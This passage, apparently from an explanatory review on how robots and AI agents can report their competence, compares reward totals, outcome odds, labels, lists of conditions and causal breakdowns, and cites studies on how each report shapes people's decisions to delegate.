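| Reward total | It expects 100 points | Which of two policies an engineer should choose for one task | The risk of capture, and what a point is worth |
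| Odds of named outcomes | 70% on time, 20% late, 10% robbed | Whether to send it tonight | Why a robbery is likely, and what would prevent it |
| Label | Good | Whether to approve, supervise or take over, when time is short | The standard behind the word, and the kind of risk |
| List of conditions | It needs working sensors and a map of at most 20 intersections | Whether a new job is within its scope of competence | The chance of success when the conditions hold, and any condition nobody listed |
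| Breakdown by cause | The route is passable, but the planner needs more time | What to change before trying again | The overall chance of success, and causes nobody measured |

Labels lose the most detail. The insurer and the gambler, whose very different risks both gave a score of 0.5, would both be labelled "good". But coarseness can also be useful. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a suggestion by the economists Dreyfuss and Hoong that AI systems deliberately give coarser signals to allow for users' cognitive biases.

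A precise number can mislead people when there is little evidence behind it. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that answers questions about its chances of success. For each action, the robot stores a success probability and the conditions that must hold. Its dance, for example, has a probability of 0.9, and the robot must start with its arms down and its head straight and remain standing throughout. For a new sequence of steps, it multiplies the probabilities of the steps, assuming 0.5 for any basic movement it has never tried, so a sequence of three untried movements gets 12.5 per cent. A listener would conclude that the robot is bad at the task, when it has no experience of it. Adding that the task is new would prevent the misunderstanding. The paper demonstrates these dialogues on a small humanoid robot but does not test whether they improve people's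 decisions.

### Outcomes or causes?

Those who favour reporting outcomes can argue that a layperson knows what a late delivery or a robbery is but has no use for knowing how deeply a system searches. She can also check predicted outcomes against what later happens. Longer messages take more time and attention, and causes are easy to misreport because designers don't always know why their system fails. The experiment with labels supports part of this argument, since one or two words derived from predicted outcomes were enough to change who drove.

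The opposing argument is that an outcome figure covers only the tasks it was measured on, while people constantly have to judge new ones. The surveys of language-model users show that, without further guidance, people judge those tasks using assumptions that suit human beings. Knowing the cause of a failure also helps someone choose a remedy. In an example from Norton and colleagues, a robot reports that it probably can't pick up a large screw. Its partner stands the screw upright to help, but this achieves nothing because the screw is too big for the gripper. The partner understands the message correctly but can't work out what to do about it, a further step that the group calls projection.

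Much of this disagreement arises because people have different decisions in mind. For a yes-or-no choice about tonight's run, the odds of named outcomes are probably the best single report, provided that someone has checked them against results. But those odds would not have saved the wedding cake, because the dispatcher needed to know that the truck brakes hard. A list of conditions could have included that.

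The existing experiments don't settle how much reporting conditions and causes helps in practice. The truck study comes closest, because solver quality is one possible cause of failure. But knowing a cause is best used to decide what to change, and participants could only approve or cancel a run. Seeing two scores may also have made people think harder than seeing one. Conlon's group compared labels with no labels, not with other kinds of report. Nobody in the surveys received a list of conditions.

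No published study appears to have compared all six kinds of report for the same agent. To do so, researchers could randomly assign each person one kind of report and ask them to decide whether to delegate a familiar task, whether to delegate one under new conditions, and what to change after a warning. They would score the decisions by their results and measure trust separately. Some reports of each kind would need to be wrong, since people followed random labels and might follow a detailed but mistaken explanation even more readily. If people given odds or labels did as well as the others on new tasks, the case for reporting outcomes alone would be much stronger. If they did well only on familiar tasks, developers who publish a success rate should also publish the conditions under which it was measured.
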